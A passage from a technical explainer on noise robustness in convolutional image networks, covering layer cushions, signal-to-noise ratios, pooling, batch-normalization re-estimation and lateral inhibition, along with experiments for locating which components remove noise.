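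This also suggests how one layer could suppress noise on ordinary images but not on unusual ones. If training aligns the strong directions with the activations of typical images, the same weights suppress noise less for an image whose activations lie mainly along the weak directions.

The formula applies to a convolution written as a matrix. The toy network's two edge filters each have six weights of size 1 and fit in four positions, so the squared Frobenius norm of the full matrix is $2\times4\times6=48$. The image with one white column has a squared length of 4, and the two feature maps have a combined squared length of 18. The noise sensitivity is therefore $48\times4/18\approx10.7$, which is below the image's 16 pixels, so noise of 10 percent shrinks to 8.2 percent. With the vertical-edge filter alone, it would shrink to 5.8 percent, because the horizontal-edge filter outputs only zeros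 for this image and so adds noise but no signal.

### Cushions in trained and untrained networks

Noise sensitivity belongs to one input at a time. To describe a layer over a whole set $S$ of training images, Arora and colleagues use the layer cushion. For a layer with weight matrix $A$ and input $a(x)$, it is the largest number $\mu$ for which

$$\mu\,\|A\|_F\,\|a(x)\|\le\|A\,a(x)\|\qquad\text{for every }x\in S .$$

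The matrix formula implies that $1/\mu^2$ is the layer's highest noise sensitivity on any image in the set. A large cushion means that the layer responds strongly to all the training images relative to the size of its weights. One atypical image is enough to make the cushion small, so Arora and colleagues allow a fraction of the images to be excluded as outliers and add the same fraction to their bound on the error.

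If a layer's weights are random, independent of the input, and have mean zero, $\|Aa\|^2$ is on average $\|A\|_F^2\|a\|^2/d$, so the cushion is about $1/\sqrt d$ and noise of 10 percent stays at about 10 percent. A cushion well above this baseline is a sign that training has aligned the weights with the signal.

Arora and colleagues compared a trained VGG-19 with a randomly initialized one and found that training greatly raised the layer cushion, especially from the eighth layer upward, where most of the weights are. They also compared two AlexNets that had both reached 100 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, one trained with the correct labels and the other with randomly shuffled ones. On validation images, the first was 77.22 percent accurate and the second 9.86 percent, which is about chance for ten classes. The network trained with correct labels had larger layer cushions.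 It also had lower activation contraction, which measures how much the ReLUs shrink the activations in the worst case.

Fitting the training images is therefore not enough to produce large cushions, at least in this pair of networks. The comparison measures cushions rather than the effect of injected noise, so it does not show directly how noise travels through a network with random weights or shuffled labels. The spread in the results is across training images, and a single pair of AlexNets cannot show how much cushions vary between training runs. Arora and colleagues cite related evidence from Morcos and colleagues (2018), who injected noise at a network's units and measured the network's output. Stability to that noise improved during training along with accuracy on new images, and it was absent in networks trained on random data.

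The cushion of a single layer does not reveal what happens over several. For that purpose Arora and colleagues define the interlayer cushion $\mu_{i,j}$, which replaces the weight matrix with the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of partial derivatives of layer $j$'s activations with respect to layer $i$'s. It is the largest number for which

$$\mu_{i,j}\,\|J\|_F\,\|x_i\|\le\|J x_i\|$$

for every training image. The Jacobian describes the effect of noise too weak to switch any ReLU on or off. Stronger noise changes which units are active, and the linear formula is then only approximate. Arora and colleagues measured this departure from linearity in VGG-19, using the noise that their compression method produces, and found it small.

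The Jacobian's Frobenius norm can be estimated without computing the whole matrix. Because $\mathbb E\|Jg\|^2=\|J\|_F^2$ for standard normal $g$, it is enough to inject very weak Gaussian noise and divide the size of the output change by the noise scale. Repeating the experiment at 1, 3 and 10 percent noise shows whether the linear approximation holds. If it does, the relative error grows in proportion to the noise. If the 10 percent curve departs from that proportion, only direct injection measures the error correctly at that strength. Bias terms and the shift in batch normalization add a constant to the output, so in most real networks the denominator of the relative error has to be the actual activation $x_j$ instead of $Jx_i$.

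For convolutional layers, the definition also multiplies $\|J\|_F$ by $1/\sqrt{n_1n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the height and width of layer $i$'s feature maps, so the interlayer cushions of convolutional and fully connected networks are not on the same scale. For the cushion of a single convolutional layer, Arora and colleagues use the norm of the filter weights, counted once, while the noise-sensitivity formula requires the norm of the full matrix, in which the weights repeat at every position. Without padding, the two norms differ by a factor of the square root of the number of positions, so confusing them can produce errors of a factor of ten or more.

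The convolutional theory also assumes that no position in a feature map has much more influence on later layers than the average position. Arora and colleagues checked this on VGG-19 by sampling positions at random. In almost all layers, the largest influence they found was close to the average. They used training images, so their results don't show what happens when one patch contains extreme values.

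Arora and colleagues wanted to explain why networks with more weights than training examples still classify new images well. They compress a layer's weight matrix by taking its inner products with $k$ random matrices, then rebuild an approximate matrix from those $k$ numbers. The resulting error affects later layers much like Gaussian noise, so the better those layers suppress noise, the smaller $k$ can be. A network that can be described with fewer numbers has less capacity to memorize its training set.

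The estimate differs sharply between early and late layers. The twelfth layer of VGG-19 has 2.36 million weights but an effective number of about 22,700, or just under 1 percent. The sixth has 590,000 weights and an effective number of 3.5 million, so the method does not reduce the count there. These figures omit constants and terms that depend on depth, so only the contrast between layers is informative. The bound also only partly explains generalization. After about 120 passes through the training data, the training error was almost zero while the test error kept falling, and the bound improved less than the test error did.

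All these quantities come from training images, and Arora and colleagues leave the extension to other images for future work. Ford and colleagues found that a network can recognize noisy versions of its training images far better than noisy versions of new ones, so a tester should also measure the curves and cushions on held-out images. Curves for random noise do not predict the curves for adversarial perturbations, which can follow the directions that the layers amplify most.

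### Signal-to-noise ratio and linear probes

Relative error treats every change in the activations alike, whether or not it affects the answer. Another approach is to separate the part of the activations that carries the signal. Fiorentinos, in *Signal to Noise Dynamics and Feature Robustness in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at Rhodes University, does this with magnetic resonance images of brain tumors. Each image comes with a mask that marks the tumor. Activations inside the mask count as signal $S$ and activations from the background as noise $N$, and the signal-to-noise ratio of a feature map is

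$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\operatorname{mean}(S)}{\operatorname{std}(N)}$$

in decibels. The ratio for a layer is the average over all images. To check whether a high ratio goes with useful features, Fiorentinos also trained a linear probe at every convolutional layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier, here a logistic regression, that receives only the activations of one layer and predicts the class of the image. Its accuracy shows how easily a linear rule can separate the classes at that depth.

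The thesis covers nine convolutional networks, first with the original images and then with added Gaussian noise of $\sigma=1.0$. In the original images, the ratio and probe accuracy rose together through the early layers of VGG16, a shallower relative of VGG-19. In ResNet50 the ratio peaked early and then declined while probe accuracy kept rising. With the added noise, the two measures came apart in most of the networks:

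| Network | Signal-to-noise ratio with depth | Probe accuracy with depth |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | falls markedly | rises to nearly perfect |
| VGG19 | falls markedly, mostly in the middle and late layers | rises to nearly perfect |
| Xception | rises, then drops sharply in the middle | rises to nearly perfect |
| ResNet50 | declines steadily | recovers partly, with large swings |
| EfficientNetB0 | relatively high early, then fluctuates | stays low |
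| DenseNet121 | levels off at modest values | stays low, with small jumps |

In VGG16, the ratio fell and probe accuracy was excellent, while in EfficientNetB0, the early ratio was relatively high and accuracy was poor. Fiorentinos concludes that the ratio alone does not reliably predict classification performance.

The formula explains part of the failure. A feature map with a value near 5 everywhere and a background standard deviation of 0.1 has a ratio of 17 decibels, although it cannot distinguish tumor from background. A map that is active in healthy tissue and close to zero in the tumor may be very informative, but its ratio is −10 decibels if the tumor mean is 0.1 and the background standard deviation is 1. The learned shift in batch normalization adds a constant to a map, which changes the ratio but not the information the map carries. The logarithm is undefined if the signal mean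 is negative, which can happen before a ReLU.

"Noise" here means the standard deviation of the background, which includes the structure of healthy tissue. That structure is the same each time the network receives the image, so a network that removed all random noise could still have a low ratio. To isolate random noise without a mask, a tester can run several noisy copies of each image through the network. The variance of each activation across copies of the same image measures noise, and the variance of its average across different images measures signal.

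Fiorentinos attributes the differences between networks to their architecture. On this view, the plain sequence of layers in the VGG networks filters noise step by step, while the skip connections of ResNet50 and the dense connections of DenseNet121 also carry corrupted activations forward. This is plausible, but the networks also differ in depth, width, normalization and many other respects, so comparing them cannot establish it.

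The nearly perfect probe accuracies also call for some caution. The best complete network in the thesis, a ResNet50, classified 92.8 percent of the separate test images correctly, and VGG19 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.886. A probe on a hidden layer can do better than the network's own classifier, but if the advantage is large, the probe may have been tested on more familiar images. For example, having slices from the same patient in both the probe's training and test sets would inflate its accuracy.

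Even a well-tested probe shows only that information is available, not that the network uses it. A probe trained on noisy activations can learn to compensate for the noise, whereas the network's later layers were trained on clean activations. Training the probe on clean activations and testing it on noisy ones is closer to the situation of those later layers. Comparing results from both kinds of probe can distinguish lost information from information that has moved to a direction the original classifier was not trained to use.

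### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares the direction of the clean activations $h$ with that of the noisy activations $h'$:

$$\cos(h,h')=\frac{\langle h,h'\rangle}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is useful for comparing layers of very different scale, but it ignores length and therefore fails to detect some extreme activations. In the toy network, an input that changes the penultimate layer from $(1,0)$ to $(10,0)$ leaves the cosine similarity at 1, although the relative error is 900 percent.

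Relative error $r$, cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths $q=\|h'\|/\|h\|$ are linked by

$$r^2=1+q^2-2q\cos(h,h').$$

Reporting $q$ next to the cosine restores the missing information. The link also shows that the cosine falls slowly under moderate noise, so a value near 1 can hide a considerable change. If the noise is at right angles to the signal, a relative error of 10 percent gives a cosine of 0.995, and an error of 50 percent still gives 0.89.

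ReLU raises the similarity further because its outputs are never negative, so the similarity between two activation vectors can't be negative either. For two unrelated vectors made by applying ReLU to standard normal numbers, the expected similarity in a wide layer is about $1/\pi\approx0.32$, not zero. Subtracting each unit's average activation over the data before computing the similarity removes this effect. This also helps with relative error, since a large constant part of the activations increases the denominator and makes the noise look smaller than it is.

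Neither measure shows whether the change affects the classification. A small change toward another class can alter the predicted class, and a large change at right angles to every row of class weights has no effect on the logits. It helps to compare the change with the distance between the activations of two different clean images. If images of different classes typically lie 40 percent of the norm apart at some layer, a relative error of 10 percent is a quarter of that distance, which is more serious than it may first appear. At the penultimate layer, the tester can also multiply the change by the class weights to calculate how much the logits move.

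### Internal noise and stability in fully connected networks

Noise can also arise inside the network, for example when analog electronics or optical devices run it. Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, simulate this in fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. The networks classify handwritten digits and use the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$ instead of ReLU, so the results apply only indirectly to convolutional networks. They add Gaussian noise at one hidden layer at a time and measure the final accuracy instead of the relative error.

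A network with a single hidden layer of 20 units had an accuracy of about 94 percent without noise. Additive noise applied after the sigmoid had almost no effect up to a standard deviation of about 0.14. At a standard deviation of 1.4, which is larger than the sigmoid's output range, accuracy fell to 31.6 percent. Noise proportional to each unit's activation reduced accuracy less, to 47.8 percent at the same setting.

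The same noise did much less damage when it entered before the sigmoid. The sigmoid is nearly flat for large positive and negative inputs, so noise there barely changes its output. ReLU is flat only on the negative side, and a strongly active unit passes noise on in full. A benefit of the same size therefore cannot be assumed for a convolutional network with ReLU, but the result is a good reason to state whether noise enters before or after the activation function.

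In Maksimov and colleagues' networks with several hidden layers, noise applied after the sigmoid did more harm in earlier layers than in later ones. This is compatible with the falling curves of VGG-19 because the experiments differ in two ways. Arora and colleagues scale the noise to each layer's activations, whereas Maksimov and colleagues use the same absolute strength in every layer. Most of their networks also have only 10 to 30 units per hidden layer. A linear layer with 20 inputs can reduce relative noise by a factor of at most $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5, even if its stable rank is 1, while a layer with thousands of inputs can reduce it far more. Their wider networks, with 350, 250 and 200 hidden units, tolerated noise better.

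Maksimov and colleagues attribute the greater damage from early noise to the weights that follow. Each weight matrix multiplies the noise variance by the number of its inputs times its mean squared weight. In the network with three hidden layers of 20 units, this product was 13.3, 17.0 and 23.8 for the successive matrices after the first hidden layer. The product omits the sigmoid, which has a slope of at most 1/4 and therefore divides the variance of weak noise by at least 16. With both factors included, weak noise would grow little or not at all between the hidden layers, so the weights alone do not fully explain the result. The calculation also describes absolute noise, and the signal may shrink or grow at the same time.

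They could reduce the damage by replacing each unit with three copies and averaging their outputs, since independent noise partly cancels. They call this pooling, but it differs from pooling in a convolutional network.

Low stable rank also appears in another theoretical result from 2026, which concerns a different kind of stability. In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) study how much a network's predictions change when one training example is replaced and the network is retrained. They consider fully connected ReLU networks with no bias terms and a single output that fit all the training data with the smallest possible weights. They prove that if an early part of such a network is stable in this sense and the next layer has a stable rank close to 1, the whole network is stable. They also construct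 an unstable network whose early part is stable but whose next layer does not have low rank.

The proof relies on the layer's leading direction. A matrix of nearly rank 1 preserves little of the activations it receives except their component along that direction. Fitting the data with small weights keeps this component away from zero, so a small change in the early layers cannot flip its sign. By the noise-sensitivity formula, such a layer would also suppress random noise very effectively if the signal lies along the same direction. El Harzli and colleagues do not show this themselves, since they do not study noise in activations. They define stable rank without the squares, as $\|M\|_F/\|M\|_2$, so a layer with a stable rank of 25 by the definition of Arora and colleagues has a stable rank of 5 by theirs.

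## Finding the parts of the network that remove noise

A tester can find out whether the filters, ReLUs, pooling or normalization reduce noise at a given depth by running a clean image and its noisy copy through the network, then changing one component's effect on the noise without changing its response to the clean image. If this increases the error in later layers, the component was removing noise.

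### Smooth filters

If every pixel carries independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in a filter's output has standard deviation

$$\sigma_{\text{out}}=\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum w^2}.$$

A three-by-three averaging filter has nine weights of 1/9, so its output noise is $\sigma/3$, compared with about $2.4\sigma$ for the toy network's vertical-edge filter. Part of this difference comes from the size of the weights, so a fair comparison divides each filter's response to its own pattern by its output noise. The averaging filter's response to a white area is 1, so its ratio is $3/\sigma$. The edge filter's response to a full black-to-white edge is 3, so its ratio is $1.2/\sigma$. Subtracting one pixel from another would give only $0.7/\sigma$. The edge filter does better than this because it averages three rows along the edge, which removes some of the noise.

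Averaging also costs detail. A white line one pixel wide leaves the averaging filter at a third of its brightness.

The Fourier transform shows the same trade-off by describing an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to changes between adjacent pixels (high frequencies). Independent noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs have most of their energy at low ones, so a filter that blocks high frequencies removes more noise than signal. The averaging filter, for example, reduces a fine checkerboard to a ninth of its contrast.

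Filters learned in ordinary training rarely remove noise. Aghdam, Heravi and Puig (2017), in *Studying Stability of Different Convolutional Neural Networks Against Additive Noise*, found that they usually pass most frequencies, including high ones. Training on noisy images narrowed the range of frequencies passed by the first layers of a CIFAR-10 network and a traffic-sign network. It also raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under strong noise (a standard deviation of 40 on a scale from 0 to 255) from 42.4 to 83.7 percent, measured on test images that the network classified correctly without noise. Its accuracy on the original test set fell from 78.6 to 76.6 percent.

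The narrower filters explain only part of that gain. Aghdam and colleagues point out that the classification layer also moved its decision boundary to fit the noisy images. They warn against judging a filter by its frequency response alone, and their own comparison of two edge filters illustrates the risk. They consider the Sobel filter, whose middle row has double weight, more tolerant of noise than the Prewitt filter, the toy network's vertical-edge filter. The Sobel filter does block the highest frequencies along the edge, but over all frequencies its ratio of response to noise is $1.15/\sigma$, slightly worse than the Prewitt filter's $1.22/\sigma$.

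Adversarial training also tends to produce smoother filters. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three networks. They measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring values and is lower for a smoother filter or feature map. When they added weak Gaussian noise to photographs, the total variation of the first-layer feature maps rose in most channels of an ordinary AlexNet but hardly changed in the adversarially trained one. The later layers of the adversarially trained network also varied less under noise, but they conclude that most of the denoising happens in the lower layers.

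The other two networks complicate the picture:

| Network | Filter variation, ordinary | Filter variation, adversarial training | ImageNet-C accuracy, ordinary | ImageNet-C accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.2 | 63.6 | 35.1% | 44.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 36.5 | 22.8 | 58.3% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.4 | 20.0 | 56.9% | 48.8% |

The accuracies cover all 15 corruptions, on photographs that both versions of a network classify correctly when clean. GoogLeNet's filters became smoother, yet its accuracy fell by almost 20 points. ResNet-50's filters became slightly rougher on average. Smooth filters can block pixel noise, but they don't obviously help against fog or blur. Adversarial training also changes much else in the network. For example, it gave the networks more units that detect colors and textures and fewer that detect objects.

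Total variation depends on the scale of a filter's weights. Halving every weight halves the total variation of both the filter and its map, although the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Dividing each filter by its L2 norm before the comparison removes this dependence.

Because convolution is linear, one can test the filters more cleanly by applying the original filters $C$ to the clean image $x$ and smoothed copies $\tilde C$ to the noise $n$, then passing $Cx+\tilde Cn$ to the rest of the network. The image keeps all its detail, so any gain in accuracy comes from the weaker noise. Here $n$ should be the clipped noisy image minus the clean image.

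### ReLU thresholds

A ReLU with a negative bias outputs zero until its input exceeds a threshold. The table compares a unit with a bias of −0.3 to one with no bias, when the input carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. "Noise" in the table is the root-mean-square change in the output.

| Signal | Clean output, no bias | Noise, no bias | Clean output, bias −0.3 | Noise, bias −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
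| 0 | 0 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.098 | 0 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.7 | 0.100 |

When there is no signal, the bias reduces the noise about fiftyfold, because the noise exceeds three standard deviations only about once in 740 draws. The weak signal of 0.2 disappears as well. The strong signal passes through with all of its noise, and because the bias lowers the output from 1 to 0.7, the relative noise rises from 10 to 14 percent. A threshold therefore removes noise from silent units, but it also removes weak signals and does not reduce the noise in active units.

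In a network with batch normalization, the threshold depends on the learned scale and shift. If $\gamma_c$ is positive, the unit is active when

$$z_c>\mu_c-\frac{\beta_c\sqrt{v_c+\tau}}{\gamma_c}.$$

This threshold is 1 for the toy network's vertical-edge map, so the impulse in the top row, which raised one activation from 0 to 1, had no effect on the ReLU's output.

Saturation at the upper end of the range could in principle limit noise in active units. In the traffic-sign tests of Aghdam and colleagues, a network with the bounded function tanh was 81.6 percent accurate under the strongest noise, and one with ReLU was 81.4 percent accurate. The networks also had different architectures, so this comparison is only weak evidence about the activation function. Chen and colleagues cite work by Rozsa and Boult (2019) in which narrowing the range of inputs that activate a ReLU improved adversarial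 robustness, but this is different from suppressing random noise.

To test how much noise the ReLUs in one layer remove, let $y$ be their clean input and $n$ the change that noise causes in it. The test replaces the normal output, $\mathrm{ReLU}(y+n)$, with $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)+n$, so that the noise bypasses the ReLUs and the clean response stays the same. The resulting increase in error in later layers measures the effect of the noise that the ReLUs were removing. Part of this noise is the negative half, which any ReLU discards. Adding $\mathrm{ReLU}(n)$ instead of $n$ at units whose clean output is zero excludes that half and shows how much the threshold itself contributes.

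### Average and max pooling

Many networks end with average pooling over each feature map. ResNet-50, for example, averages 7 by 7 positions for an image of standard size. If the noise is independent at all 49 positions, averaging divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{49}=7$. If every pair of positions has a correlation of $\rho$, the result for $N$ positions is

$$\sigma_{\text{pooled}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}.$$

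A correlation of only 0.1 weakens the reduction from sevenfold to just under threefold. Some correlation is likely because the units in a deep layer respond to overlapping parts of the image.

Averaging also weakens the signal. A feature with activation $a$ at $k$ of the 49 positions contributes $ka/49$ to the average, so its signal-to-noise ratio is $k/7$ times the ratio at a single position. Pooling therefore improves the ratio only if the feature is active at more than seven positions. A ReLU before pooling changes this ratio because it removes some of the noise at positions where the feature is inactive.

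Max pooling, by contrast, biases the output upward when a map is flat apart from independent noise. The largest of 49 values lies on average $2.2\sigma$ above the true one, and the largest of 196 lies about $2.7\sigma$ above it, because a larger map is more likely to contain a high noise value. If one position has a much stronger signal than the rest, max pooling passes on the noise at that position.

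Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, argue that larger feature maps help before average pooling but not before max pooling. They assume that the changes in a feature map are independent, have mean zero and lie between $a$ and $b$. For a map of height $H$ and width $W$, the probability that the pooled value changes by at least $t$ is then at most

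$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2HWt^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{(b-a)\sqrt{\log\sqrt{2HW}}}{t},$$

for average and max pooling respectively. With changes between −1 and 1 and $t=0.5$, the bound for average pooling is 0.4 percent for a map of 7 by 7 and less than one in ten billion for a map of 14 by 14.

The bound for max pooling grows with the map, but this does not show that max pooling gets worse. A change cannot exceed $b-a$, and for any map with at least four positions the bound is greater than 1 for every $t$ up to that limit, so it rules nothing out. A simulation by Xu and colleagues is better evidence. They added random perturbations to the input of a network with random weights. As the maps grew, the disturbance after average pooling fell, while the disturbance after max pooling rose. The contrast may be smaller in a trained network, because trained features can have clear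 peaks, which random weights need not produce.

Xu and colleagues enlarged the feature maps of AlexNet, VGG16 and two ResNets, either by enlarging the input image or by moving the filters in smaller steps. Both clean accuracy and adversarial robustness improved. Noise averaging may not be the whole reason, because enlarging an image by repeating pixels also repeats their noise, and averaging identical copies of noise does not reduce it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real feature maps rarely meet the independence assumption and that very large maps may widen the range $b-a$ enough to cancel the benefit.

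For average pooling, the tester can run many noisy copies of an image and divide the noise variance before pooling by the variance after it. The result is the effective number of independent positions, which equals 49, the number of positions pooled, only if the noise is uncorrelated across positions. To measure how much correlation weakens the noise reduction, the tester can take the noise at each position from a different noisy copy, which removes the correlation but keeps the strength of the noise. The section on outlying pixels covers how pooling treats a single extreme value.

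### Re-estimated batch statistics

The means and variances that batch normalization stores during training are wrong for corrupted images. In the toy network, Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.5$ adds $6\times0.25=1.5$ to the variance of each edge map, ignoring clipping. The variance rises from 4 to 5.5 in the vertical-edge map and from 1 to 2.5 in the horizontal-edge map. Normalizing with the stored values then gives standard deviations of 1.17 and 1.58 instead of 1.

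Replacing the stored statistics with those of the noisy images restores the variance of both maps to 1. This shrinks signal and noise by the same factor within each map, so their ratio does not improve. The correction still helps because it shrinks the noisier map more. Noise makes up 60 percent of the variance in the horizontal-edge map, compared with 27 percent in the other. Subtracting the new mean also removes the constant that earlier ReLUs add by discarding negative noise, which brings the next ReLU's threshold closer to where it was in training.

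Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this on ImageNet-C without changing any weights. For a batch of $n$ images, they combined the stored statistics (subscript $s$) with those of the batch (subscript $t$):

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\mu_t,\qquad \bar v=\frac{N}{N+n}v_s+\frac{n}{N+n}v_t .$$

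The constant $N$ sets how many images the stored statistics count for. The table gives the mean corruption error of four ResNet-50s (lower is better).

| Training | Stored statistics | Batches of 8 | Several thousand images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Adversarial noise | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| AugMix (mixed image transformations) | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

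These scores average all 15 corruptions, so they do not isolate the gain on pixel noise. Schneider and colleagues tested 25 networks from a standard library, and all of them improved, typically by about 10 points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), published at about the same time, also found a significant improvement from adapting the statistics.

Few images are needed if they all have the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues ignored the stored statistics ($N=0$), about 8 images were enough to beat the unadapted ResNet-50, and the gain leveled off after 16 to 32. With $N=16$, a single image lowered the error from 76.7 to 71.4. One image can be enough because the statistics are computed over every position in a feature map, and early maps have thousands of positions.

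Mixed corruptions are harder to adapt to because a single mean and variance cannot fit both fog and impulse noise. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) studies Tent, a method that re-estimates these statistics and also adjusts the learned scales and shifts to make the network's predictions more confident. Batches of 64 worked well with one type of corruption but did not give accurate statistics for a mixture of all 15. Increasing the batch size to as much as 1,024 helped, but accuracy was still lower than when the network adapted to each corruption separately.

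Later papers differ on how much weight to give batch statistics. In *SPeaR* (2026), weighting stored and batch statistics equally gave the lowest error on corrupted CIFAR images at batch sizes of 4, 16, 64 and 256. The formula above with $N=16$ would give the stored statistics a weight of 80 percent at a batch size of 4 and 6 percent at 256. The *SPeaR* method also makes other updates, so equal weights may not be best for re-estimation alone. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (2025) corrects the quantiles of the activations, not only their mean and variance, and its advantage over other methods was larger with batches of 512 than with 128. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, lists 200 as a common batch size for corrupted CIFAR images but describes dependence on batches as unrealistic for deployed systems.

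Recent tests still show large gains, though usually for combined methods. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) reports that using batch statistics and averaging the outputs for each image and its mirror image raised accuracy at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C from 57.7 to 79.9 percent. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), Tent raised accuracy at that severity from 56.5 to 81.4 percent. Re-estimating the statistics without Tent's other adjustments also clearly improved on the unadapted network at every severity.

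The benefit of re-estimating batch statistics depends on how the network was trained. Schneider and colleagues found that re-estimation lowered the error of a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. For the same architecture trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the error barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it rose from 45.7 to 47.3. A ResNet-50 with group normalization, which calculates its statistics from one image at a time, had an error of 72.4, lower than with stored batch statistics but higher than with re-estimated ones.

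Estimating the new statistics on a separate set of noisy images and then fixing them keeps the results from depending on which images share a batch. Replacing the stored statistics in one layer at a time shows where they do the most harm. Schneider and colleagues found the largest mismatch in the early and late layers that shrink the feature maps, so these are a sensible place to start. Replacing only the mean or only the variance distinguishes a shifted threshold from a wrong scale. The images used for estimation must resemble those the network will receive, because unfamiliar objects would change the statistics for reasons unrelated to noise.

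### Lateral inhibition

Lateral inhibition means that the neighbors of a unit regulate its output. ConwayNet, by Cohen and Gilmore, adds it to each layer as a fixed rule inspired by Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which the number of live neighbors determines whether a cell lives or dies. In the smaller of their convolutional networks, the output is

$$y=(1-s)\,B(m)+s\,S(m),$$

where $s$ is the unit's own activation, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $m$ is the mean of the eight neighboring values in the layer's input. The "birth" gate $B$ peaks at $m=5/8$ and the "survival" gate $S$ at $m=3/8$. Neither has any learned parameters. A fully active unit over an isolated white pixel has $m=0$ and an output of about 0.01. If three of the eight neighbors are white, as they might be on the stroke of a digit, the output is about 0.52. The rule thus combines a local average with a threshold on that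 average.

A shallow network with two convolutional layers gained 14.7 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 32.8 points on EMNIST, which adds letters. These gains are averages over Gaussian, shot and impulse noise at the five standard severities. Their 95 percent intervals, which cover variation across training runs and test images, were 13.9 to 15.5 and 31.4 to 34.2 points. A wide residual network with 40 layers, trained on CIFAR-10, gained 6.3 points, with an interval from 4.4 to 8.3. On the official CIFAR-10-C files, accuracy rose from 68.8 to 74.8 percent under Gaussian noise and from 76.3 to 79.2 percent under impulse noise.

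The shallow network lost about one point of clean accuracy on MNIST and EMNIST and a few points on images of clothing and Japanese characters, while the wide residual network gained 0.8 points. Cohen and Gilmore chose the rule and other settings during development without setting aside separate data for the final evaluation. Cohen also has a pending patent application on the method. The large gains on the shallow network are well outside the reported intervals, but an independent replication would be valuable.

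Much of the benefit of lateral inhibition on MNIST comes from the empty background. When Cohen and Gilmore replaced background pixels with noise, the shallow network with lateral inhibition was still 96.3 percent accurate, while the ordinary one was 67.0 percent accurate. When they replaced the same number of pixels on the digit, the network with lateral inhibition scored 60.5 percent and the ordinary one 74.4 percent. Shot noise leaves black pixels black, and both networks scored 85.0 percent on the official MNIST-C shot noise test. Photographs seldom have an empty background, which may be one reason for the smaller gain on CIFAR-10. Another may be that the wide residual network applies an ordinary convolution before any lateral inhibition.

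Training time can also change the result. Cohen and Gilmore followed one pair of fully connected networks with two hidden layers for 500 passes through the data. On MNIST, the ordinary network's accuracy loss from noise shrank from about 13 points to 4.5. On the Japanese character dataset, the loss for the network with lateral inhibition grew from 2.1 to 6.2 points. On three of the four datasets, the network with lateral inhibition lost less accuracy early in training, but the ordinary one lost less by the end. Lateral inhibition can therefore look better when the networks are compared at equal clean accuracy but worse when they are compared at equal training time. They did not run this test on convolutional networks, so it is not known whether the gains there would shrink too.

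### Distinguishing a cause from a side effect

A component can change along with noise suppression without causing it. Adversarial training in AlexNet and GoogLeNet came with smoother filters, but also with many other changes, so comparing two finished networks cannot show which changes suppress noise.

One remedy is to replace the component with a simpler one that shares only some of its properties. Cohen and Gilmore did this with the shallow network on MNIST, training a new set of networks for each substitute. An "input blur" mixes a local average of the layer's input into its output, while an "output blur" uses a local average of the output instead. Surround modulation is an older filter that contrasts the center of a region with its surroundings.

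| Component | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 76.4% |
| Lateral inhibition | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Input blur, 95 percent | 97.9% | 90.9% |
| Input blur, 90 percent | 98.8% | 87.2% |
| Output blur, 95 percent (one network) | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Surround modulation | 99.1% | 86.7% |

The stronger input blur recovers nearly all of the gain, so the Game of Life rule is largely unnecessary for noise suppression in this network. Most of the suppression comes from regulating the output by a local average of the input. The output blur recovers less than half of the gain, so smoothness alone is not enough.

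Retraining leaves open the possibility that the component removes no noise itself but led the other layers to learn more robust weights. Cohen and Gilmore checked this by training one shallow network in which the rule still acted on activations but no gradient passed through its gates. Accuracy under noise was 91.8 percent, compared with 92.2 percent for normal training, so the gradients through the gates were not the source of the gain. However, the rule still scaled the gradients that reached the weights. Letting the noise bypass the component in the finished network, as in the ReLU test, would address the question without retraining.

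To test whether the noise at a given point matters, one can run the network on the noisy image but replace the component's output with its output for the clean image. If the classification does not improve, the noise at that point did not affect the answer, and a component that removes it has little practical value even if it sharply reduces the relative error. In a residual network, one should also replace the activations in the skip connection, which would otherwise carry noise around the component.

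Components can also depend on one another. Suppose a silent unit receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, which an averaging filter reduces to 0.1 before a ReLU. The root-mean-square noise in the output is:

| | No bias | Bias −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 0.212 | 0.082 |
| With the filter | 0.071 | 0.0014 |

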